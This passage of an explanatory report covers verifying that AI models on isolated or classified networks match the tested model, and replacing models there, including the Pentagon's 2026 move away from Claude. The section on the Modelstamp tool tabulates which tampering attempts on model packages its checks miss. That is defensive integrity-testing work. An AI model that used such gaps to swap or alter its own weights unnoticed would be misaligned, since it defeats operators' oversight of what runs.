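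An air-gapped site would probably take much longer than a public service to notice a serving fault. Suppose a fault spoils 0.8% of answers and users report one bad answer in 100. A public service with a million requests a day would get 80 reports daily. A headquarters with 2,000 requests a day would get one report about every six days, so it would take about a month to get five, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. Even a stray Thai word in an answer might not stand out if the analysts work on Thai documents.

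Anthropic could also compare platforms. A fault that appears on its own API but not on Amazon's or Google's clouds must come from something the API does differently. An isolated site has only its own results, and two sites with the same fault might each dismiss it as a local oddity. A site could partly make up for this by comparing its model's answers with recorded answers from a trusted copy.

Diagnosis would be harder for the developer. Anthropic's engineers could read conversations users chose to submit, but a classified conversation can't leave the network even if the analyst wants to report it. The developer would have to rely on cleared staff inside or try to trigger the fault with unclassified prompts on its own machines. It might not be able to reproduce a fault like the compiler one there, because that fault depended on batch size and neighbouring operations. The site has one advantage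 over the customers Chishti and colleagues describe, because its operator can keep a complete record of what changed and when.

Repair would usually be slower too. Anthropic needed two weeks to get its routing fix onto every connected platform, and delivery across an air gap would add to that. Rolling back a change can be much faster. Anthropic ended the output corruption and initially stopped the compiler fault this way. A site could do the same within hours if it had kept the previous software and had permission to reinstall it.

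The strongest argument for the restricted site is that it changes less often. Anthropic's worst week in 2025 followed several deployments within a few days, and all three problems of 2026 began with a change meant to improve the service. If a site installs a release only after it has run on the public service for two months, millions of other people can find many of the release's faults first.

Whether an isolated site receives a serving fault depends heavily on when its software was copied. If such a site had run Anthropic's TPU software, a copy from 20 August 2025 would have contained the old workaround without the new compiler fault. A copy from 27 August would have contained the fault, and the site would have kept it until the next delivery, perhaps for months after the public service had recovered.

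Leaving the software unchanged also does not fix a fault like Zhipu's, which appears only under heavy load. A lightly used site might run for a year without the fault appearing, then get garbled answers on the first night of a crisis, when everyone logs in at once. Before relying on the system, the operator could test it with as many simultaneous requests as it would face in a crisis.

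## Checking that the installed model is the tested model

An operator can check for a serving fault at the site by comparing the installed model with the one the laboratory tested. Checking the files takes minutes. Comparing the two models' answers takes longer, but it tests parts of the serving stack that file checks don't cover.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the laboratory's hash and the site's hash match, the two files are identical.

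Checking the installed model's hash works only if the site can trust its copy of the expected hash. Someone who tampers with the weights on a disk can also replace a hash stored beside them. A digital signature lets the site detect the replacement. The developer signs the hash with a private key that it never shares, and the site checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures.

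The model's behaviour also depends on the software that runs it, so the package should include a manifest listing the software versions used in testing. The site compares this list with the versions it has installed.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a program that saves a model's hash and a list of software versions in a separate file, then checks both before loading the model. Checking before loading matters because some file formats can run hidden code during loading.

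Dhekne saved models in one software environment and used Modelstamp to check them in another, in 14 combinations. In ten, a package that the model relied on had changed, and Modelstamp identified the right package each time. In the other four, nothing relevant had changed, and Modelstamp gave no warning, even when six unrelated packages had new versions.

Eight further tests imitated tampering:

| What the attacker does | Modelstamp's response |
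|---|---|
| Changes the model but not the manifest | Rejects |
| Edits the hash in the manifest | Rejects |
| Replaces a signed package with an unsigned one | Rejects |
| Signs a replacement with an unknown key | Rejects |
| Replaces both the model and an unsigned manifest | Accepts |
| Edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepts |
| Signs a replacement with the real shared key | Accepts |
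| Puts back an older signed package | Accepts |

Dhekne had predicted all eight results, including the four acceptances. The results show that the program works as intended, but they don't measure how many real attacks it would stop, especially since Dhekne designed both the program and the tests.

Modelstamp's optional signatures use a secret key that the sender and receiver share, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. Public-key signatures prevent this, but they do not stop someone from delivering an old package. If a courier brings last year's release to an air-gapped site, its hash and signature will both be valid. The site also needs to know which release to expect, preferably from a message sent by another route.

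The program checked about 307 mebibytes per second in Dhekne's tests. At that speed, checking a model with 20 billion two-byte weights would take about two minutes, so an operator could repeat it at every restart.

Modelstamp tracks only nine software packages, mostly for models that analyse tables of data. It does not track GPU drivers or PyTorch, a library that much language model software relies on. A manifest for a language model should include both, along with the GPU type, numerical precision, sampling settings and system prompt.

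### Correct files with the wrong behaviour

A hash covers the file on disk, but the serving software can change the weights after reading them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) made deliberately faulty copies of two models by changing a start-up setting in vLLM so that it rounded the weights to 4 bits. A setting like this leaves the original files and their hashes unchanged.

The model can also receive the wrong prompt. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weights model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On a set of 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, which are instructions to run a program or search, while the engineer's copy produced 218.

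There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, a fragment of program notation appeared in the prompt in its place.
- vLLM discarded some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the official format.

Moonshot fixed the first two problems by changing the chat template, a file supplied with the model to arrange messages into a prompt. The old template would have passed a hash check because it matched the one Moonshot had published. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized models in public collections that do not work at all, and an exact copy of one of these models would also pass a hash check.

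After the fixes, the engineer's copy made about 1,000 valid tool calls but still made more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's service runs an additional program that prevents such calls, so even a perfect installation of the published files would not behave exactly like the official service.

### Comparing distributions of answers

To detect faults like these, the operator has to compare the models' outputs. Rounding can make even correct copies word an answer differently, so the comparison has to distinguish normal variation from a real change.

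In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared services from companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models with a trusted copy of the weights. They collected answers from each service and from the trusted copy, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their measure of difference was the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. If P is the trusted model and Q the one under test, the squared discrepancy is

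MMD² = (average similarity of two answers from P) + (average similarity of two answers from Q) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the installed copy answers "yes" 70% of the time. An exact-match kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ.

- Two answers from the tested model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
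- Two answers from the installed copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the distributions were the same, and 2 if one model always output "yes" and the other always output "no".

Two samples of answers from the same model will differ a little. To allow for this, the operator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the operator needs about 62 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 70%.

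Exact matching works poorly for longer texts because two sampled paragraphs are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. "An attack is likely" and "An attack is possible" match in three positions out of four, so the kernel gives them a high similarity score. It works less well when one answer has an extra word near the beginning, which shifts all the later words out of position.

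### What the test found in commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, either by quantizing them or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test's median power, its chance of detecting an altered model, was 77.4%.

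The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from full-precision arithmetic, but it usually detected further training, even after 42 small updates to the weights. Training on computer code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia passages, which supports the earlier point that training on one subject can affect answers on others.

In summer 2024 they examined 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They accepted either full precision or 16-bit arithmetic as correct, and set the false alarm rate at 1%. Eleven services deviated from Meta's weights:

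| Company | Services that deviated |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together.ai | 0 |

Liang co-founded Together.ai, which passed every test. He and his co-authors disclosed this and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the test only measures difference, so it can't show whether a service's answers were worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy. The services have probably changed since 2024, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than as a guide to today's providers.

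An outside customer also has to decide which differences are legitimate. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers use different system prompts and sampling settings, so comparing them all with one reference can cause false alarms. Allowing for every legitimate setting weakens the test. In the paper's experiments, other tests that allowed for the same range of settings could not detect a provider that secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

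The operator of an isolated site has an easier task than these customers because it knows the intended settings and can test each server separately. It may also be able to read the model's logits, which few commercial services provide.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a quick check that needs only a model's text output. It identifies models from one-token answers, using tendencies such as favouring certain numbers when asked for a random one. This could show that someone has loaded the wrong model, but it detects subtler changes less reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that an audit's ability to detect 4-bit weights depends on both the model and the test prompt.

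### Comparing token by token

Karvonen and colleagues get more information from each answer by controlling the randomness. vLLM chooses a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × random number

Adding random numbers from the right distribution to the tokens' scores and choosing the token with the highest total gives each token the same chance as drawing directly from the probabilities. Two correct copies of the model that use the same seed add the same random numbers, so they should nearly always choose the same token.

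In the earlier "An attack is" example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers give these totals:

| Next token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible | 2 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| likely | 1 | 1.28 | 2.28 |
| certain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trusted copy chooses "possible". If the other copy chooses "likely", the margin between the two totals is 0.02, and rounding could explain the different choice. If it chooses "certain", the margin is 1.80, so the cause is probably something other than rounding.

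The trusted copy then reads the other copy's whole answer and computes a margin for every token. It computes each margin from the text the other copy had written up to that point, so an early difference does not make every later token look wrong. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from correct copies matched exactly.

The faulty copies also matched most of the time, so the test has to average the margins over many tokens. The next table shows how well the test separated correct and faulty copies of Qwen3-30B when false alarms were limited to 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

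| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 in place of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ten thousand tokens is only about 20 answers of 500 tokens each, so the test takes little compute. It missed the small change in temperature because the correct copies ran on two types of GPU and already varied considerably. When both copies ran on matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change too.

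An average can also hide a rare fault. In another experiment, a faulty copy chose at random between the two leading tokens 1% of the time. In Qwen3-30B, the average margin did not reveal the fault, but a score based only on the largest margins identified it reliably from 10,000 tokens. An operator should therefore check both the average and the largest margins, especially since Anthropic has had a compiler fault that appeared only intermittently.

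The method works in practice without shared seeds if the model uses greedy decoding. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

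A second version of the method compares numbers from inside the model, which the software compresses into a short fingerprint for each token. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But the fingerprints do not cover how the software chooses a token, so a site that relied on them alone could miss a sampling fault.

### Testing vendors with known scores

Moonshot AI publishes a simpler set of checks for vendors that run its models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company acknowledged that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors. Karvonen and colleagues note that some vendors' tool calls had only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference.

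According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the original check replays Moonshot's prompts and compares the tool calls with the official ones. When the vLLM engineer ran it after the fixes, the installed copy called a tool in 85% of the cases where it should have, and about 18% of the calls it made were in cases where it shouldn't have called one.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the six parts of the newer Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first checks that the server enforces the correct settings, because wrong sampling settings had caused many of the problems users reported. The model then reads text in images for a five-minute test that can reveal basic faults in image processing. Maths problems with very long answers can reveal KV cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. The remaining tests cover other images, tool calls and programming.

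The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives the official scores but no error rate for deciding whether a vendor has passed. One of the tests, AIME 2025, has 30 maths problems, and the official score is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each. The standard error over those 960 answers is roughly 0.4 percentage points, so a vendor that scored 95% would almost certainly have a real fault.

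These scores are easy for a customer to understand, and they cover the whole system, including the parts that format prompts and read tool calls. But a small change in the weights may barely affect them, so they complement a token-level comparison rather than replace it.

### A procedure for an isolated site

A site could combine these methods by using reference outputs, which are answers recorded from a trusted copy of the model. The laboratory would do the first four steps, and the site would do the rest.

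1. **Fix the package.** Save the exact weights, chat template, software and settings that the laboratory tested, with a hash of every file and a manifest.
2. **Choose the prompts.** Write a few hundred unclassified prompts that resemble the site's work. Include long documents, conversations with several turns and tool calls, and fix any date that the template inserts.
3. **Record the reference outputs.** For each prompt, save the tokens that entered the model, the greedy answer, several sampled answers with their seeds, and the leading logits at each step.
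4. **Measure normal variation.** Repeat the runs with every GPU type and batch size that the laboratory considers acceptable. Also run a few deliberately faulty copies to confirm that the comparison can detect them.
5. **Carry everything in.** Sign the recordings and send them across the boundary with the weights. The site checks the signatures, hashes and manifest before it loads anything.
6. **Compare the inputs.** Check that the same tokens enter the installed model. This step involves no rounding, so even one different token means that the template, vocabulary file or system prompt is wrong.
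7. **Compare the calculations.** Feed the recorded answers through the installed model and compare its logits and margins with the recorded ones.
8. **Compare new answers.** Send the prompts through the same application that analysts use, and compare the distribution of answers, refusals and tool calls with the reference outputs.

The sixth step would have exposed the missing marker in Kimi K2's prompts before anyone looked at an answer. The last step matters because the seventh can bypass the filters and the code that reads tool calls. *MemVanta* (2026) recommends testing new inference software in a similar order, starting with internal values and logits, then generated text, then performance on tasks. A mismatch found early is easier to trace to a cause such as the wrong vocabulary file or a quantization error.

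If the site can reproduce the laboratory's hardware, software and batch sizes exactly, it can require identical results. Otherwise, it needs to set a tolerance for differences. In either case, the comparison shows only that the two copies behave alike on these prompts. The site needs separate tests to determine whether the model is fit for a particular task.

### Setting the tolerance

The site will reject correct installations if the tolerance is too narrow and accept faulty ones if it is too wide. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far each run is from an ideal full-precision calculation and looks for differences larger than rounding normally produces.

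*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets the tolerance for checking part of a model's arithmetic at twice the largest error in a series of correct runs. Figures from Karvonen and colleagues show how such a rule might work for a whole model. The table gives the margin that only one token in 1,000 exceeds.

| Copy of the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
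| Correct, using vLLM on two GPU types | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 4.02 |
| Temperature 1.1 in place of 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 1.11 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.07 |

For Llama, a tolerance of twice the largest correct value is 0.30. Both quantized copies are far outside it, and the copy with the wrong temperature is right at the limit. For Qwen, the same rule gives a tolerance of 8.04, so every faulty copy in the table would pass.

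The value of 4.02 came from a copy on a different type of GPU from the reference. The correct vLLM copies on the same type had values of at most 0.72, which gives a tolerance of 1.44. With that tolerance, both quantized copies would fail, but the copy with the wrong temperature would still pass. A correct copy on the same type of GPU would also fail if it used Hugging Face's inference software instead of vLLM, because its value was 5.24. A laboratory that knows which GPUs and inference software the site has should therefore record the reference outputs with the same combination. It also shouldn't rely on one number, since the averages that Karvonen and colleagues used could detect 4-bit weights even across GPU types.

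They also suggest setting the limit by choosing a small known change that the operator is willing to accept, such as an 8-bit KV cache, and rejecting anything that differs from the tested model by more than that. The limit then reflects the operator's decision about acceptable behaviour, so an operator who considers an 8-bit cache too risky would set a stricter one.

Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. A weekly check with a 1% false alarm rate would raise one about every two years on average, which is manageable. If the site made 20 independent comparisons each week at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% per week. The operator can set a lower false alarm rate for each comparison, or repeat a failed one with new samples before taking the model out of service.

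### Who records the reference outputs

Anyone with suitable hardware can record reference outputs for an open-weights model. For a closed model such as Claude Gov, the customer would normally need the developer to record them. Outputs from the developer's public service are a poor substitute, because that service may include extra programs like the one that blocks invalid tool calls for Kimi K2.

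If the customer trains the model further on classified data, staff inside the network would have to record new reference outputs there.

The site also has to trust whoever runs the comparison. An administrator who secretly replaced the model could also replace the checking program, or send only the test prompts to the correct model. The risk is smaller if someone else runs the checks from a separate machine and mixes the test prompts with ordinary requests.

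A cryptographic proof could reduce the need for this trust by giving evidence that particular weights produced a particular answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports such a proof for a model with 70 billion weights. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. But preparing the model took 5.4 hours, and producing one answer with its proof took another 13.9 hours, so the method is far too slow for daily use.

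## Replacing a model on a classified network

Comparing a model's outputs with reference outputs is a useful check only while the model is meant to stay the same. A replacement model should answer many prompts differently, so the operator has to find out which tasks it can still do properly. The Pentagon had to do this on many systems at once in 2026, after it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude.

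### The 180-day order

When talks with Anthropic failed, Hegseth allowed a transition of at most six months. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told every part of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That period ended on 1 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the memorandum 6 March and says contractors also had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Department work.

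Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence had priority. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" and thought most vendors would struggle to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chain.

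The Department fixed the replacement date first, so testing had to fit into the time remaining, whereas an operator who replaces a model voluntarily can wait until the new one passes its tests. Amodei had repeatedly told the Department that Anthropic would help if the Department chose another supplier.

### What the new model has to reproduce

Loading different weights is quick. A source close to Palantir said it is "simple to swap out the models", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Most of the work is in what people have built around the old model.

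Suppose an application summarises intelligence reports. Its system prompt asks for a brief summary and a reliability grade from A to F, and the model can search earlier reports. The table gives examples of what might go wrong when the model is replaced, even if the new model is better on average.

| What the application relies on | What the new model might do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write one sentence for "brief", where the old model wrote three | Summaries lose detail |
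| Output format | Write "Grade: B" where the next program expects "B" | The program stops or stores nothing |
| Tool calls | Answer without searching | Summaries omit earlier reports, with no error message |
| Refusals | Decline lawful questions about explosives | Analysts get no answer |
| User habits | Get dates wrong, where the old model got place names wrong | Analysts check the place names and miss the dates |

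Formatting errors are usually the easiest to find, because a program can check every answer for them. A skipped search is harder to notice, because the summary still reads well.

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code. The information came from two people who spoke to Reuters, one of whom said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Ordinary code that Claude Code wrote keeps working without Claude, but a prompt that engineers tuned for Claude may get worse answers from another model.

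Developers also complained that they would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still building workflows on Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. These accounts all come from anonymous sources, most of whom disliked the order, so they are better evidence of what kinds of work the change involved than of how much.

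Users' habits take longer to change than software. People who have used a model for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. She told Scientific American that she expects a slightly higher risk of it early in a transition, when people are still looking for Claude's mistakes and the new model makes different ones. She also said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons. A person would therefore have to miss a bad answer from its replacement before it did any harm, but that person would have less practice at spotting it.

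The new system also needs approval. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If he was right, a network facing a 180-day deadline would need faster approval or an exemption to avoid a period without any model.

### How far the removal has gone

On 17 March the Department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

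Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the classified AI workloads had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier.

On 5 October, 34 days after the deadline, the Department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC, whose report appears as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, had asked about Claude because several people said the Department still used it widely. They said the Department was still using it the previous week to help with research, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. That is compatible with Michael's timetable, but "widely" fits poorly with his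 figure of 90%, unless the remaining tenth of the work involved many people. It is also hard to reconcile Michael's statement that Maven's move happened months earlier with Kahn's comment to the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made quick removal difficult.

The most recent statement is narrower than the October announcement. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, so its wording deserves some caution. His answer leaves room for other uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Mythos model. According to news reports from around April in the California court's record, the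 National Security Agency, part of the Department, was starting to deploy Mythos.

Claude has therefore probably left the classified military systems, but the public evidence is the Department's own account. By that account, the move took seven months, much less than Saunders estimated for certification. The Department may have rushed the approvals, or some of the replacement models may already have had approval.

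It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Six months earlier, in March, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Michael was defending his own decision, the contractor opposed it, and neither gave any figures. The models may also have changed between the two remarks.

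### A new model every month

The Department wants to replace models routinely. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires the latest frontier models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the requirement slightly more loosely, as a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables" deployment within 30 days, which is a target for the process rather than a deadline for every system.

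To help meet it, Hegseth asked for faster reciprocity, where one part of the Department accepts another's approval. He also told the chief digital and AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy and report the results to Michael every month. These figures give managers a reason to install models quickly. Neither summary of the strategy mentions also counting the tasks that stopped working.

Michael has a good argument against keeping the same model. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because its supplier might have fallen behind competitors. An old model's knowledge and abilities also go out of date.

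One official told Vincent that, with Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, lacking agents, access to programs and a connection to email. Installing a newer model there would not add any of these.

Frequent replacement also causes disruption, and the amount depends mostly on how long testing and repairs take. Suppose each replacement takes six weeks of tests, prompt changes and retraining for users. A site that replaces its model once a year spends about an eighth of the year in transition, and one that does so every three months spends almost half. Using three suppliers can triple the testing, because prompts that work for one model need checking on the others. Michael's multi-model policy protects the Department against a supplier that falls behind,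 but it requires more testing.

An ageing model gradually falls behind newer ones, but its users already know its faults, whereas a replacement can suddenly fail at a task the old model handled. Installing a new model within 30 days of its release also gives public users only a few weeks to find its faults before it is used on the classified network.

A sensible compromise would be to test every important release within 30 days but install it only if its gains on the site's own tasks justify the disruption. A serious security flaw would justify a faster change. This assumes the customer can decline an update, which is not always true, as the Google case showed.

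### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Users of public AI services had this problem earlier, often without having chosen a new model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, as Chishti and colleagues recount.

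The figure suggests that GPT-4 became much worse at programming in three months. The objection is that some of the measured declines reflected the format of the answers. A direct-execution test runs the model's output unchanged, so a correct program fails if a newer version puts formatting marks around the code for display in a chat window.

The objection is right about the model's ability, but a customer whose software ran the output unedited would still have seen the same failures as the researchers. An engineer can remove formatting marks with a line of code, whereas a model that can no longer write the program needs a new prompt or a replacement. A regression test should therefore score format and content separately. In the earlier example, "Grade: B" would fail on format and pass on content, so the operator would know to fix the program that reads the grade.

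### Contracts, test suites and gates

*Test Before You Deploy*, the April 2026 paper by Chishti and colleagues, turns this kind of testing into a procedure for deciding whether to accept an update. It has three parts:

- A production contract lists what the application needs from the model, with measurable thresholds.
- A test suite groups prompts by the kind of risk a failure would create and gives each group its own score.
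- A compatibility gate compares each score with its threshold. If any score falls short, the update waits until someone has reviewed it.

The paper illustrates this with an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass a set of tests, and some other tests are mandatory. All of its JSON, a strict text format programs use to exchange data, must be valid. The security audit must find no violations.

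Separate scores for each group of prompts matter because the average can rise while one group's score falls. Suppose a suite has 900 database prompts and 100 JSON prompts. The old model passes 95% of the database prompts and all the JSON prompts, for an average of 95.5%. The new model passes 98% of the database prompts and 80% of the JSON prompts, which raises the average to 96.2% even though one JSON answer in five now breaks the program that reads it.

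For the intelligence summaries, a contract might require every summary to keep warnings about unreliable sources, every grade to be a single letter from A to F, and the model to answer each of 200 lawful questions on sensitive subjects. Someone who knows the work has to write these requirements, because the developer's benchmarks do not cover them and the developer may not be allowed to see the reports.

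A gate that requires a 100% pass rate also needs a fixed number of runs, because a model that gets the format right 99.9% of the time will nearly always pass 20 runs but will probably make at least one mistake in 1,000. An operator could instead allow one format error in 1,000 and have the next program reject any answer that breaks the format. A stricter threshold and more runs make sense for a failure that nobody can catch afterwards, such as a missing source warning.

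### The trial on seven Claude models

Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, using 25 prompts that covered login functions, data checking and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's public web interface and collected the answers by hand.

Login and database functions mostly stayed stable from model to model, while output on JSON tasks varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested objects. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task needed Python. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised, which could break any program written to catch the old type.

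On one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. The more cautious answer may well be better, but a program that has always received a filled-in record may not be built to handle an empty one, so the operator has to decide whether to change the output contract or the prompt.

These examples support the claim that a newer or larger model can break a format that an older one followed, but they cannot show how often this happens. A model that passed 25 independent prompts without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The paper gives examples instead of pass rates, and it states that the prompts and thresholds were chosen by judgement. Some answers passed in one run and failed in the next, and three to five runs are too few to separate such variation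 from a real difference between models.

The trial is nevertheless closer to the situation on a classified network than the paper's main subject, which is online services that change without notice. Most of the trial's comparisons were between models with different names, which is the kind of comparison an operator makes when replacing a model. The operator could also fix the exact version and sampling settings, which the researchers could not.

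### A paired regression test

An operator with more prompts can measure the change properly. Suppose the site has 1,000 prompts with clear pass criteria and gives all of them to both models. The old model passes 920 and the new one 930. These totals hide how many individual results changed:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Old model fails | 50 | 30 | 80 |
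| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 910 prompts with the same result for both models contain no evidence about which is better. The other 90 do. If the models were equally good, each of these 90 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and the operator would expect about 45 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. If b is the number of former passes that now fail, and c the number of former failures that now pass, the statistic is

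(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 50)² / 90 ≈ 1.11

If the two models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of tests. It would reach 1.11 or more in about 29% of tests, so chance could easily have produced this split. With 90 changed results, the split would have to be at least 55 to 35 to show a clear difference.

The new model's pass rate is one percentage point higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 points worse to 2.9 points better. The test therefore does not establish either that the new model is better or that the two models are equal.

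Forty tasks that used to work now fail. If the prompts are representative of those at a headquarters that sends 2,000 a day, about 80 requests a day that used to succeed will fail, and about 100 that used to fail will succeed. Analysts will probably notice the new failures first, because they have built their routines around tasks that worked. Chishti and colleagues cite earlier researchers who call such cases "negative flips" and found them in updates that improved average performance.

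The operator should therefore read each of the 40 failures. Suppose 25 have the right content in the wrong format, nine omit a source warning and six are refusals. An engineer can probably fix the 25 format errors by changing a prompt or the program that reads the answers. The nine missing warnings might be enough to block the release, even though they are less than 1% of the test. After any fix, the operator has to run all 1,000 prompts again, since a prompt change that restores the warnings could break something else. Testing on a second set of prompts that the engineers have not seen helps show whether the fix works beyond the examples they studied.

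Some of the 40 may not be real changes, since server load alone can alter a final answer. Running the old model twice on the same prompts shows how many results change without any replacement. If 15 of its passes turn into failures on the second run, some of the 40 are probably noise too. Repeating each changed prompt ten times on both models would separate tasks that now fail every time from those that already failed occasionally on the old model. Ten runs of one prompt still count as one pair in McNemar's test, which assumes independent pairs.

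Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass when a new model is tested. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that proposes how to recover from faults in a chemical plant, while a separate program checks each proposal before it is carried out. The tutorial recommends replaying recorded faults on every update and judging the new model by whether the checking program accepts its proposals, not by how closely its wording matches the old model's. It also recommends recording the model's exact version with every decision, so that engineers can trace a later problem to the model that caused it. The tutorial gives no performance figures, so it offers engineering advice and does not test the method.

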